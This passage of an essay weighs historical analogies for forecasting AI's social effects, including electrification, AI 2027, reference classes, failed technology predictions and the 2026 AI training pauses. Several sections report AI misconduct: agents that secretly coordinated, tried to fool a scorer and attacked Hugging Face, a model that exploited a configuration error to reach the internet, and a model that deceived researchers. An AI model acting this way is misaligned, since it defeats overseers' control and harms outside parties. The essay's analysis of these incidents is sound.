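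Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here too, because better AI does not remove limits that lie outside it. Suppose a hospital needs three years to change how it treats patients. Half of that time goes on planning, software and training, and half on approvals, negotiations and waiting for results. If AI made the first half ten times as fast, the change would take

3 × (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.65 years

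Even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below a year and a half.

New firms might avoid some of these delays because they have no old departments to rearrange. Hanson describes past changes of growth mode similarly, with a small, fast-growing sector expanding inside the old economy until it dominates. Suppose that AI-run firms account for 1% of output and double in size every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. Total growth would be only about 4% in the first year, which would not seem unusual. After seven years, the AI-run firms would produce about half of all output.

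Hanson also observes that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. AI-run firms would still need electricity, land, customers and permission to operate. The argument that AI can reorganise work is therefore strongest for software and other purely digital businesses, and weaker for hospitals, courts and construction.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

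*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed forecast of a sudden break. In its story, the AI at an invented company called OpenBrain becomes good enough in early 2027 to take over the company's programming, and then speeds up its research. By the end of the year AI is better than people at almost all mental work. In 2028 converted car factories are producing about a million AI-designed robots a month. In one of the story's two endings AI kills almost everyone, and in the other the company slows down and a small group of people stays in control.

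The robot factories show how much the forecast depends on AI reorganising the physical economy as well as offices. The forecast assumes that superintelligent planners could direct the conversion of factories and that governments competing with one another would remove regulations, two advantages that electric motors did not have.

In February 2026, the authors graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. They estimated that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. If everything in the scenario happened at 65% of the predicted pace, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. That would still be extremely fast compared with electrification.

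The authors have revised their forecasts in both directions. The scenario was never their average forecast, and Kokotajlo's median when they published it was 2028. By the end of 2025 he expected AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company in late 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland expected it in early 2032. In April 2026 they changed these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, each about a year and a half earlier. Such large shifts within a few months indicate how uncertain the dates are. The dates are also for programming, where AI can test its work in seconds, so even if they were accurate, the million robots would still be in doubt.

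### Systems that act

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using computers themselves, can try another way to reach a goal after the first one fails. A dynamo could injure people, but it could not do this.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the codes, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained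 them, although OpenAI had set up no such check. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, had three investigators at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot".

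Software has escaped its makers' control before. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between machines and disabled thousands of them, a sizeable share of the internet at the time. Engineers responded with better security, and someone who thinks of AI as normal technology could expect the same this time. The worm, however, followed a method its author had written, while OpenAI's agents divided up the work, invented rules for coordinating it and changed their plans as they learned more. Better security may still contain such agents, but its designers will have to anticipate methods that nobody has programmed.

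The incident is stronger evidence about control than about speed. It supports the claim that AI can organise work to some extent, since hundreds of agents did so without being told to cooperate. But they were working on computers, where they could try an idea and see the result almost at once, and they spent days on a problem that did not exist. The incident may also make firms more cautious. An AI system can reorganise a company only if it has access to the accounts, records and staff, and METR's report gives managers a good reason to withhold that access.

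## The view that past cases cannot settle the question

Some people conclude that history cannot settle what AI will do, because the answer depends on which past case is chosen for comparison. A forecaster who compares OpenAI's agents with the Morris worm may expect better security to contain AI, while one who compares them with a gang of burglars may expect the agents to adapt. The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone can tell a good comparison from a bad one.

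### What makes an analogy a good argument

An argument from analogy starts with two things that are alike in known ways and concludes that they are probably alike in some further way. Philosophers call the familiar thing the *source* and the less familiar thing the *target*. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and thought it reasonable to suppose that they might have living creatures too.

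The philosopher Paul Bartha explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) why counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that lines of the same length do. A closer similarity can even weaken the argument. Some scientists take the microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes as a hint that life could exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer and probably better suited to life.

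Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test in 1966. She listed the features of the known case in one column and the matching features of the new case in another. The rows show what the two cases have in common, and the columns show how the features within each case are causally related. A similarity supports the prediction only if it is causally tied to the predicted outcome in the known case. The argument also fails if the new case lacks something essential to that causal link. Physicists once learned a good deal about heat by treating it as a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that the total amount of heat, unlike the amount of a fluid, can change.

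Bartha thinks Hesse's causal test is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, including colour, crooked path and power to melt metals. Metal points attracted electricity, so he predicted they would attract lightning. He was right, though he knew of no cause that linked the twelve similarities to the attraction. Bartha therefore accepts a strong correlation in place of a known cause, provided no critical difference would stop the correlation from holding in the case being predicted.

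John Norton, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones and thinks each depends on particular facts about the case. Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formula exists, but objects that Norton's theory would leave people without a useful test for most analogies.

Bartha also distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion probable from those that only make it worth investigating. Franklin used the second kind when he listed similarities between lightning and electricity and ended with "Let the experiment be made." Most comparisons between AI and earlier technologies are of the second kind, so they cannot by themselves justify a claim that some outcome has, say, a 70% chance.

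### Electricity and AI, row by row

Hesse's method can show which likenesses people rely on when they expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

| Electricity in American factories | AI in organisations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in most industries | Useful in most industries | Alike |
| Owners first attached motors to the old shafts | Many people use chatbots within the old procedures | Alike |
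| The largest gains required a new factory layout | The largest gains may require reorganised work | Unknown |
| Owners had to replace machines that still worked | Most office staff can use the computers they have | Different |
| Power was expensive until the utilities expanded | Subscriptions are cheap compared with wages | Different |
| A motor could not plan the new layout | AI can draft procedures and write software | Different |
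| Owners could usually rearrange a factory as they liked | Hospitals, banks and courts often need outside approval | Different |
| A motor on every machine took about 40 years to become normal | The time AI will take | To be predicted |

Wide usefulness, the top row, explains why a technology might eventually have large effects, but it adds almost nothing to the forecast of slow adoption because it does not explain a delay. It is usually what people have in mind when they call AI "the new electricity".

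The forecast depends mainly on the need to reorganise, and nobody yet knows how much reorganising AI will require. The rows on equipment and price are reasons to expect AI to spread faster than motors did, while the row on outside approval is a reason to expect it to spread more slowly. If AI could do most of the reorganising itself, that would be a critical difference in Bartha's sense.

Historians cannot say how much of electricity's 40-year delay each obstacle caused. The comparison therefore gives good reason to expect some delay wherever organisations have to change how they work, but little reason to expect it to last 40 years.

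### The reference class problem

To avoid relying on one comparison, forecasters usually place the new case in a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, and see how often the outcome occurred. But every case belongs to many classes, and the outcome may be more common in some than in others. In 1866, the English logician John Venn discussed the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to 61. Suppose that 80% of Englishmen his age live that long, but only 30% of people with tuberculosis do.

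The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which here might be fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis. But a narrower class has fewer members, so chance affects the result more. The typical error is about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of cases with the outcome and n is the number of cases. If p is 30%, the error is one percentage point with 2,100 cases and ten points with 21. The narrowest class for AI might be technologies that can do intellectual work in most fields, and it has no earlier members at all.

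Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance. Many philosophers had thought it affected only those who define probability as how often something happens. Defining probability as a personal degree of belief does not solve the problem. If any degree of belief is allowed, the number gives other people no reason to act on it, and if the evidence has to support the belief, the forecaster must still decide which evidence is relevant.

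Hájek partly solves the problem by treating every probability as conditional. Smith has an 80% chance given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman and a 30% chance given that he has tuberculosis, and the two statements do not conflict. Hájek admits that an insurer still would not know which figure to use.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for any single case. An insurer with a million customers can check its forecasts against what happens to smokers, Londoners and miners, and correct them for each group. Someone predicting the effects of AI cannot do this because they have only one case.

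### AI in four classes

If AI is a general-purpose technology, the natural forecast is decades of slow gains followed by large ones, with most institutions surviving in changed form. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 such technologies in history, beginning with the domestication of plants. Forecasts of AI's timing usually rest on three of them: steam, electricity and computers.

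If AI is a weapon, how fast it spreads depends more on rivalry than on price. Hiram Maxim invented his machine gun in the 1880s, but a British infantry battalion still had only two machine guns when the First World War began. By 1918 it had more than thirty light ones. Armies might likewise use AI cautiously for years and then adopt it very quickly once they feared defeat. But nuclear weapons are weapons too, and only nine countries have them eight decades after their invention. A forecaster who compares AI to machine guns will expect it to spread to every army, while one who compares it to nuclear weapons may expect a few governments to control it.

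If AI instead followed the pattern of software, it would appear everywhere quickly, but organisations would run it alongside their old systems for a long time. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing, so a new program can reach millions of people in days, often with faults that its makers repair later. Old programs are much harder to remove. In the 2020s the United States tax authority still processed individual returns with a system from the 1960s.

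Treating AI as a new intelligent species changes the question from how institutions will adopt it to whether it could displace humanity. That could happen even if firms and hospitals never learned to use it. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Modern humans displaced them by competing for much of the same food and land, so AI would displace people in the same way only if it had aims of its own that conflicted with theirs. Dogs are also intelligent, but people bred them to be useful, and developers select AI models for usefulness too. The comparison with dogs fails if AI becomes more capable than its owners.

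Each reference class contains cases that support different predictions, so choosing a class doesn't settle the question. Forecasters also tend to pick famous successes, which makes displacement look more common than it was.

### Three assumptions behind the dispute

Fisher and Severini, whose history of failed singularity dates came up earlier, doubt that better technical knowledge would end the disagreement. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to match human abilities and remake society, and "skeptics", who do not. The two groups disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how much of history a forecast should consider, and whether inventions will keep overcoming the obstacles to further progress.

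The debate over machine intelligence matters less for displacement than Fisher and Severini suggest. It goes back to philosophers such as John Searle, who denied that running a program could amount to understanding. But Chegg lost customers to ChatGPT whether or not ChatGPT understood algebra, and the machine-written proofs of 2026 are already changing what mathematicians do.

Forecasts depend heavily on the span of time the forecaster chooses, and no experiment can show which span is right. Growth appears to speed up in a record that begins in 10,000 BCE, but looks steady in one limited to the United States since 1820. Kurzweil traces his trend back to the Big Bang. The economist Daron Acemoglu refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

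For the last assumption, Fisher and Severini compare how fast innovations grow with how fast bottlenecks do, meaning the unsolved problems that hold back progress elsewhere. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if innovations grow faster, it accelerates towards a singularity. People can at least collect evidence on this, such as Bloom's finding that research productivity has been falling, though that finding describes research by people.

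They also argue that transformationalists have a heavy burden, because they need all three assumptions to go their way. If each had a 70% chance and the three were independent, the chance of all three would be

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

That is a good reason to reject claims that AI will inevitably transform society, but a one-in-three chance that it will is still cause for concern. People who predict transformation may also have less to prove than this, because steady progress could in principle produce human-level AI without any acceleration.

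Surveys of AI experts do not avoid these assumptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on such surveys in *Superintelligence* (2014) instead of Kurzweil's curves. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and only 31% of those invited to the later survey replied. People who think human-level AI is a serious prospect were probably more likely to attend and answer.

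### Fifty-five comparisons and the policies they favour

The choice of comparison also affects what governments do. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023). He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has, and noted what each one highlights for policymakers. His list includes versions of all four classes above.

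| If AI is like | Policymakers tend to think about |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Effects on industry, and how the gains are shared |
| A weapon | The laws of war, terrorism and the spread to other countries |
| Software | Bugs and open-source development |
| Humanity's successor | The long-term future, and obligations towards other kinds of being |

A comparison can decide who wins in court. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the programs as collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders of the programs compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, a comparison that suggests training does not infringe copyright. American law might protect a chatbot's maker from liability for false statements if judges treat the chatbot as a search engine, but not if they decide it writes the statements itself.

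Comparisons do not always have so much influence. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about a city where crime was described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Readers of the "beast" version were more likely to want tougher policing, but most readers of the "virus" version wanted it too. Maas would have policymakers ask which features a comparison leaves out, and what they would do differently if they had started from another. He does not look for the one correct analogy for AI.

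The survey is weaker evidence against forecasting than it may seem. A general who compares AI with a weapon may want a larger budget and still be right about how rival armies will behave. Testing that prediction requires examining the causal link, not the general's motives.

### The quarrel over the "outside view"

In 1993, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished between forecasting from the *inside view*, by imagining the steps ahead, and from the *outside view*, by looking at the record of similar cases. Kahneman had once worked with a team writing a school curriculum, whose members took the inside view and expected to finish in about two years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

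Robin Hanson applied this lesson to AI in a 2008 debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He argued that people who imagine a project in detail tend to overlook what could go wrong, so they should first ask what happened in similar cases. He compared AI with earlier jumps in economic growth and doubted that one small project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. He later described the choice as between abstractions, and preferred those that researchers had already tested on many familiar cases.

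His opponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, accepted the outside view for curricula and student essays, where the same causes operate each time. But he thought AI was too different from earlier inventions for their record to be much help. He invented a dialogue to show how the method could go wrong. In it, Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. When another character points out that dying is not much like falling asleep, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view.

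Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), after someone on the forum LessWrong had classed belief in superhuman AI with prophecies of a coming new world, none of which had come true. He complained that people used the phrase “outside view” to end a discussion and imply that anyone who continued was being unreasonable. He thought this was fair only when the evidence was strong enough to settle the question, as when repeated experiments had all found the same large effect.

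In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) suggested dropping the term. He had once urged people to use the outside view more, but found that they applied the name to extending a trend, deferring to experts, and distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of the term's uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He worried that people trusted weaker methods because they shared a name with Kahneman's well-regarded one. He also rejected the claim that people must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen an AI takeoff, replying that the outside view would work much better if there had been many.

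As an example of a real reference class he cited work by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how likely an ambitious technology is to arrive in the first year that researchers seriously attempt it. Using several classes of past cases, he settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for AI that can do almost any mental work. Each year of failure then lowers the estimate. If the chance in the first year is 1 in N, and n years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next m years is

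m / (N + n + m − 1)

Research began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. Davidson's estimates of the chance of success by 2036 ranged from about 1.5% to 9%. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do, so these figures were only a starting point, and progress since then has made them a poor guide today. The highest estimate is six times the lowest, which shows how much the choice of reference class matters even when someone uses the method carefully.

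Several readers defended the distinction. One agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view had made the argument sound stronger than it was, but still found it useful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms. Another thought people should ask what a speaker means by the term. That seems the better advice, since the abuses Kokotajlo describes come from vagueness, and a new word could become vague too.

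### Why forecasters still need past cases

Forecasters who reason from mechanisms still rely on history, but they use past experience of one part of the process instead of the history of a whole technology. The claim that AI researchers will speed up progress depends on how much extra progress came from adding human researchers in the past. Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" draws on what happens when a firm hires a person.

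Breaking a forecast into steps can improve it, because the steps often have far more precedents than the whole. Nobody has seen AI transform a health service, but hospitals have installed thousands of computer systems, repeatedly retrained nurses and waited for many approvals. A forecaster can estimate each step from its own record and then add up the estimates. The total can still be wrong, because the steps may affect one another in ways that don't appear in any of the records.

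Declining to forecast is not neutral. An American who enters medical school in 2026 to become a radiologist will usually finish training in about 2035. A government that keeps paying for the same number of training places is in effect betting that AI will not greatly reduce the need for radiologists by then. Acemoglu's ten-year limit is sensible for an economic estimate, but a school that trains people for forty-year careers cannot adopt it. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Fisher and Severini warn that companies and governments that think human-level AI is inevitable will race to build it first.

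The sceptics are right that no single comparison deserves much confidence. But people can still make forecasts if they state the causal link they rely on, so that others can test it. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly in medicine because approvals take years should expect it to spread faster in trades that need no approval. If it spreads just as slowly there, the explanation is probably wrong, even though the forecast for medicine looked right.

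Using several classes can also show where two people disagree. Suppose they are estimating the chance that AI will displace most office professions within fifteen years. They agree that it would be 5% if AI behaves like earlier general-purpose technologies, 10% if it behaves like a weapon, 30% if it behaves like software and 60% if it behaves like a new species. They differ only in how much weight they give each class.

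| Class | Chance of displacement | First person's weight | Second person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | 5% | 70% | 20% |
| Weapon | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Software | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| New species | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 12% | 38% |

The averages are only as exact as the weights, which are guesses. But almost all of the gap comes from the last class, so the two people should argue about whether AI systems will pursue aims of their own rather than about the history of electric motors.

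They may not need to agree before they act. If a retraining programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if displacement happened, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of displacement is above 5%, so both people should support it. If the programme costs $5 billion, the threshold rises to 25%, and only the second person should support it.

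## Predicted displacements that failed, came late or were held back

The chances of displacement in the last comparison were invented. To estimate real ones, a forecaster would have to count how often technologies have displaced the institutions they threatened. Histories are a poor source for this count because historians write mostly about technologies that succeeded.

### How the record exaggerates displacement

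Suppose people claim that each of 100 technologies will doom some institution, and 10 of them do. If histories record all ten successes but only one of the 90 failures, a reader will find 11 cases and ten displacements. Displacement will seem to happen 91% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. In general, the rate a reader sees is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the true rate, s is the share of successes that histories record and f is the share of failures. Even if histories recorded ten of the 90 failures, the apparent rate would be 50%.

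The failures that people remember are also unusual. Historians still write about the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858 that lost money carrying passengers, but not about the many dull inventions that nobody bought. Even cases chosen to illustrate a theory may not fit it well, as King and Baatartogtokh found with Christensen's 77 examples.

Collections of foolish predictions have the opposite bias, since their compilers look for failures. The forecasts below are famous mainly because they were wrong, so they can show how such forecasts fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

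### Schoolbooks, electricity, universities and paper

In 1913 Thomas Edison, who was selling films, told the *New York Dramatic Mirror* that books would soon be obsolete in public schools. He expected films to change the school system completely within ten years. The education historian Larry Cuban found in *Teachers and Machines* (1986) that most teachers used films only occasionally. Projectors were expensive and often unavailable when a teacher wanted one, and few films fitted the lesson. Pupils also could not easily rewind a film that the whole class was watching, the way they could reread a difficult page.

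Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". People still argue about whether he meant nuclear fission or fusion, which no power station uses yet. Uranium costs little per unit of electricity, but reactors are expensive to build. The two newest American ones, in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and opened about seven years late. Nuclear plants supply a little under a fifth of American electricity. Customers pay for it by the unit, and they would have to pay for the wires even if generation were free.

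Online courses looked like a stronger threat to universities than films had been to schoolbooks. In 2011, about 160,000 people enrolled in a free AI course that Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig taught online through Stanford. The next year Thrun, founder of the online-teaching company Udacity, told *Wired* that in fifty years the world might have only ten institutions of higher education. But few students finished such courses. In *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that about 3% of those who joined Harvard's and MIT's online courses in 2017–18 completed them. Among those who had paid for the chance to earn a certificate, 46% did.

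Udacity turned to job training, while universities put their own courses online. By 2022 about half of American students were taking at least one course online. Online teaching spread widely without displacing the universities. Thrun's forecast was for 2062, so it has not strictly failed, but there is little sign of it coming true.

Other forecasts came true, but late. In 1975 *BusinessWeek* reported a prediction that businesses would be using less paper for records and letters by 1980. Instead, computers and cheap printers helped offices use more. American demand for printing and writing paper peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by more than half. The forecast would have seemed a failure in 1999, but it now looks about twenty years early.

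### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's advice

Geoffrey Hinton, whose team won the ImageNet contest in 2012, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than they could within five years, or ten at most. Ten years have now passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in that time. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before.

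The growth in radiologist numbers is smaller after adjusting for population. A Yale study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. The count ends too early to show any effect of the latest AI.

Hospitals offered 1,241 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than in 2025, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). The share they filled fell from 98.4% to 97.6%, so students may be slightly less keen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

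Many radiologists do use AI. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarises a 2025 article in *Works in Progress*, puts the figure at 48%. In a survey of 215 breast-imaging specialists, about 47% had adopted AI for detecting cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. In Britain 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025, but even for drafting reports, its most helpful use, only 24% of departments said that it had reduced their workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*.

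Hinton was partly right about the technology. AI models have beaten radiologists on some standard tests since 2017, though their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points in a different hospital. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's talk, says AI does well where someone has collected plenty of clean data on a specific question. Most questions lack such data, and people still have to choose which questions to ask.

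His larger mistake was to treat reading images as the whole job. It takes up only about 36% of a radiologist's time, and the rest goes largely on talking to patients, teaching and administration. Suppose AI halved the time spent on images, which would cut the work per case by 18%. American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If the rest of their work grew in proportion, the total would be

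0.82 × 1.25 = 1.025

so hospitals would need slightly more radiologists than before. They also have a legal reason to keep them, because the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI. If hospitals had followed his advice in 2016, the United States would have lost more than a thousand new radiologists a year during a shortage. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the job will not disappear until AI can do all of its tasks. That is true, but many radiologists could lose their posts much sooner. If AI halved radiologists' total work per case, the number of cases would have to double to keep them all employed.

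### Forecasts that expected too little

People have also underestimated new technologies. For example, Modis estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off near 72%. Fisher and Severini point out that an S-curve is a reasonable choice for a share of the population, which cannot exceed 100%. Modis's S-curve therefore suited the question, but the early part of such a curve is a poor guide to its limit.

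In the early 1980s the consulting firm McKinsey reportedly told the telephone company AT&T that about 900,000 mobile phones would be in use by 2000. By then more than 100 million Americans had one. The astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in *Newsweek* in 1995 that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. American newspapers cut more than half of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020.

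Stoll and Hinton made nearly opposite mistakes. Stoll judged the internet by the slow, disorganised version he was using and underestimated how much it would improve. Hinton correctly expected image recognition to improve, but he overlooked the rest of a radiologist's work. A forecast about AI and a profession can go wrong in either way, so past failed predictions don't simply justify scepticism.

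### A lesson based on doubtful history

Forecasters also borrow general rules from history without checking the cases behind them. According to the *sailing ship effect*, an old technology improves fastest when a new one threatens it. In the usual story, shipbuilders who faced competition from steam improved sailing ships more in fifty years than their predecessors had in three centuries. W. H. Ward named the effect in 1967, and management writers turned it into a warning that incumbents fight back. If the effect held for AI, threatened professions would raise their standards and survive longer than expected.

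Sandro Mendonça re-examined the original case in *The "Sailing Ship Effect"* (2013). He found that the most important improvements to sailing ships had other causes and came before steam was a serious competitor on the main ocean routes. Steam was slow to compete there because early marine engines burned so much coal that a steamship on a long voyage had little room left for cargo. Shipowners wanted the fast clippers of the 1840s and 1850s largely for the tea trade and the gold rushes. Steam tugs even helped sailing ships by towing them in and out of harbour.

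Steamships were already carrying mail across the Atlantic by 1840, so some builders of sailing ships may have seen the threat coming. But that would be hard to prove from the ships alone, and the usual story holds only if sailing ships improved because of competition from steam, not if both technologies just happened to improve in the same century.

Gas lighting is a better example than the sailing ship of incumbents improving an old technology in response to a new one. Gas companies adopted the incandescent mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in a flame, after electric light had begun to take their customers. But John Howells doubted in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (2002) that such responses are common. A forecaster who expects lawyers or accountants to respond this way should explain what they could improve, since the sailing ship is weak evidence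 that they will.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Some technologies arrive late because the people who develop them hold them back. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Berg had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

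About 140 scientists, along with lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to restart most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Some experiments would require bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and researchers would continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued rules for the scientists it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than feared.

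The pause lasted months and did not prevent displacement. Human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in 1982 and gradually replaced most insulin extracted from pigs and cattle. Pausing was relatively easy because few laboratories could do the experiments and many depended on the same funder. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that this approach would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

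### The training pauses of 2026

AI companies compete for customers and investors, but they held back their own work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the pause applied to the latest models the company meant to release, and that its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

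In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before restarting. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a separate review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

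OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in tests the model had gone beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for an improved Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public model that OpenAI rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development.

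On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage that gives a model its basic abilities. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that the company's smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

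Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is small compared with how much the companies have sped up. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a company working at double speed lost six full weeks in a year, it would still do 92 weeks of work at its old pace in the remaining 46.

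Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer that everyone slowed down, but each has a reason to continue whatever the others do. A company that slows down alone falls behind, and one that continues while its rivals slow down gains an advantage. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole industry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

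Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day it announced its delay. They had been trading for less than two weeks, and other news may have contributed, but investors did not obviously punish the company. The biologists of 1975 had a stronger reason to cooperate, because the NIH could withhold their grants. Amodei wants a law that would block the training or release of models above certain levels of capability until their safety had improved to match. Such a law could delay AI much longer than the pauses so far, which are too short to affect a forecast measured in decades.

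### What separated the failures from the successes

In most of the failed forecasts, the technology did only part of the institution's work, or people could not adopt it without someone else's approval. This seems less true of the successful displacements.

| Institution and challenger | Did the challenger do the whole job? | Could users switch on their own? | Did the institution lose its role? |
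|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbooks and film | No | No, schools had to buy equipment | No |
| Universities and free online courses | No, most gave no degree | Yes | No |
| Radiologists and AI | No | No, insurers require a physician | No |
| Photographic film and digital cameras | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
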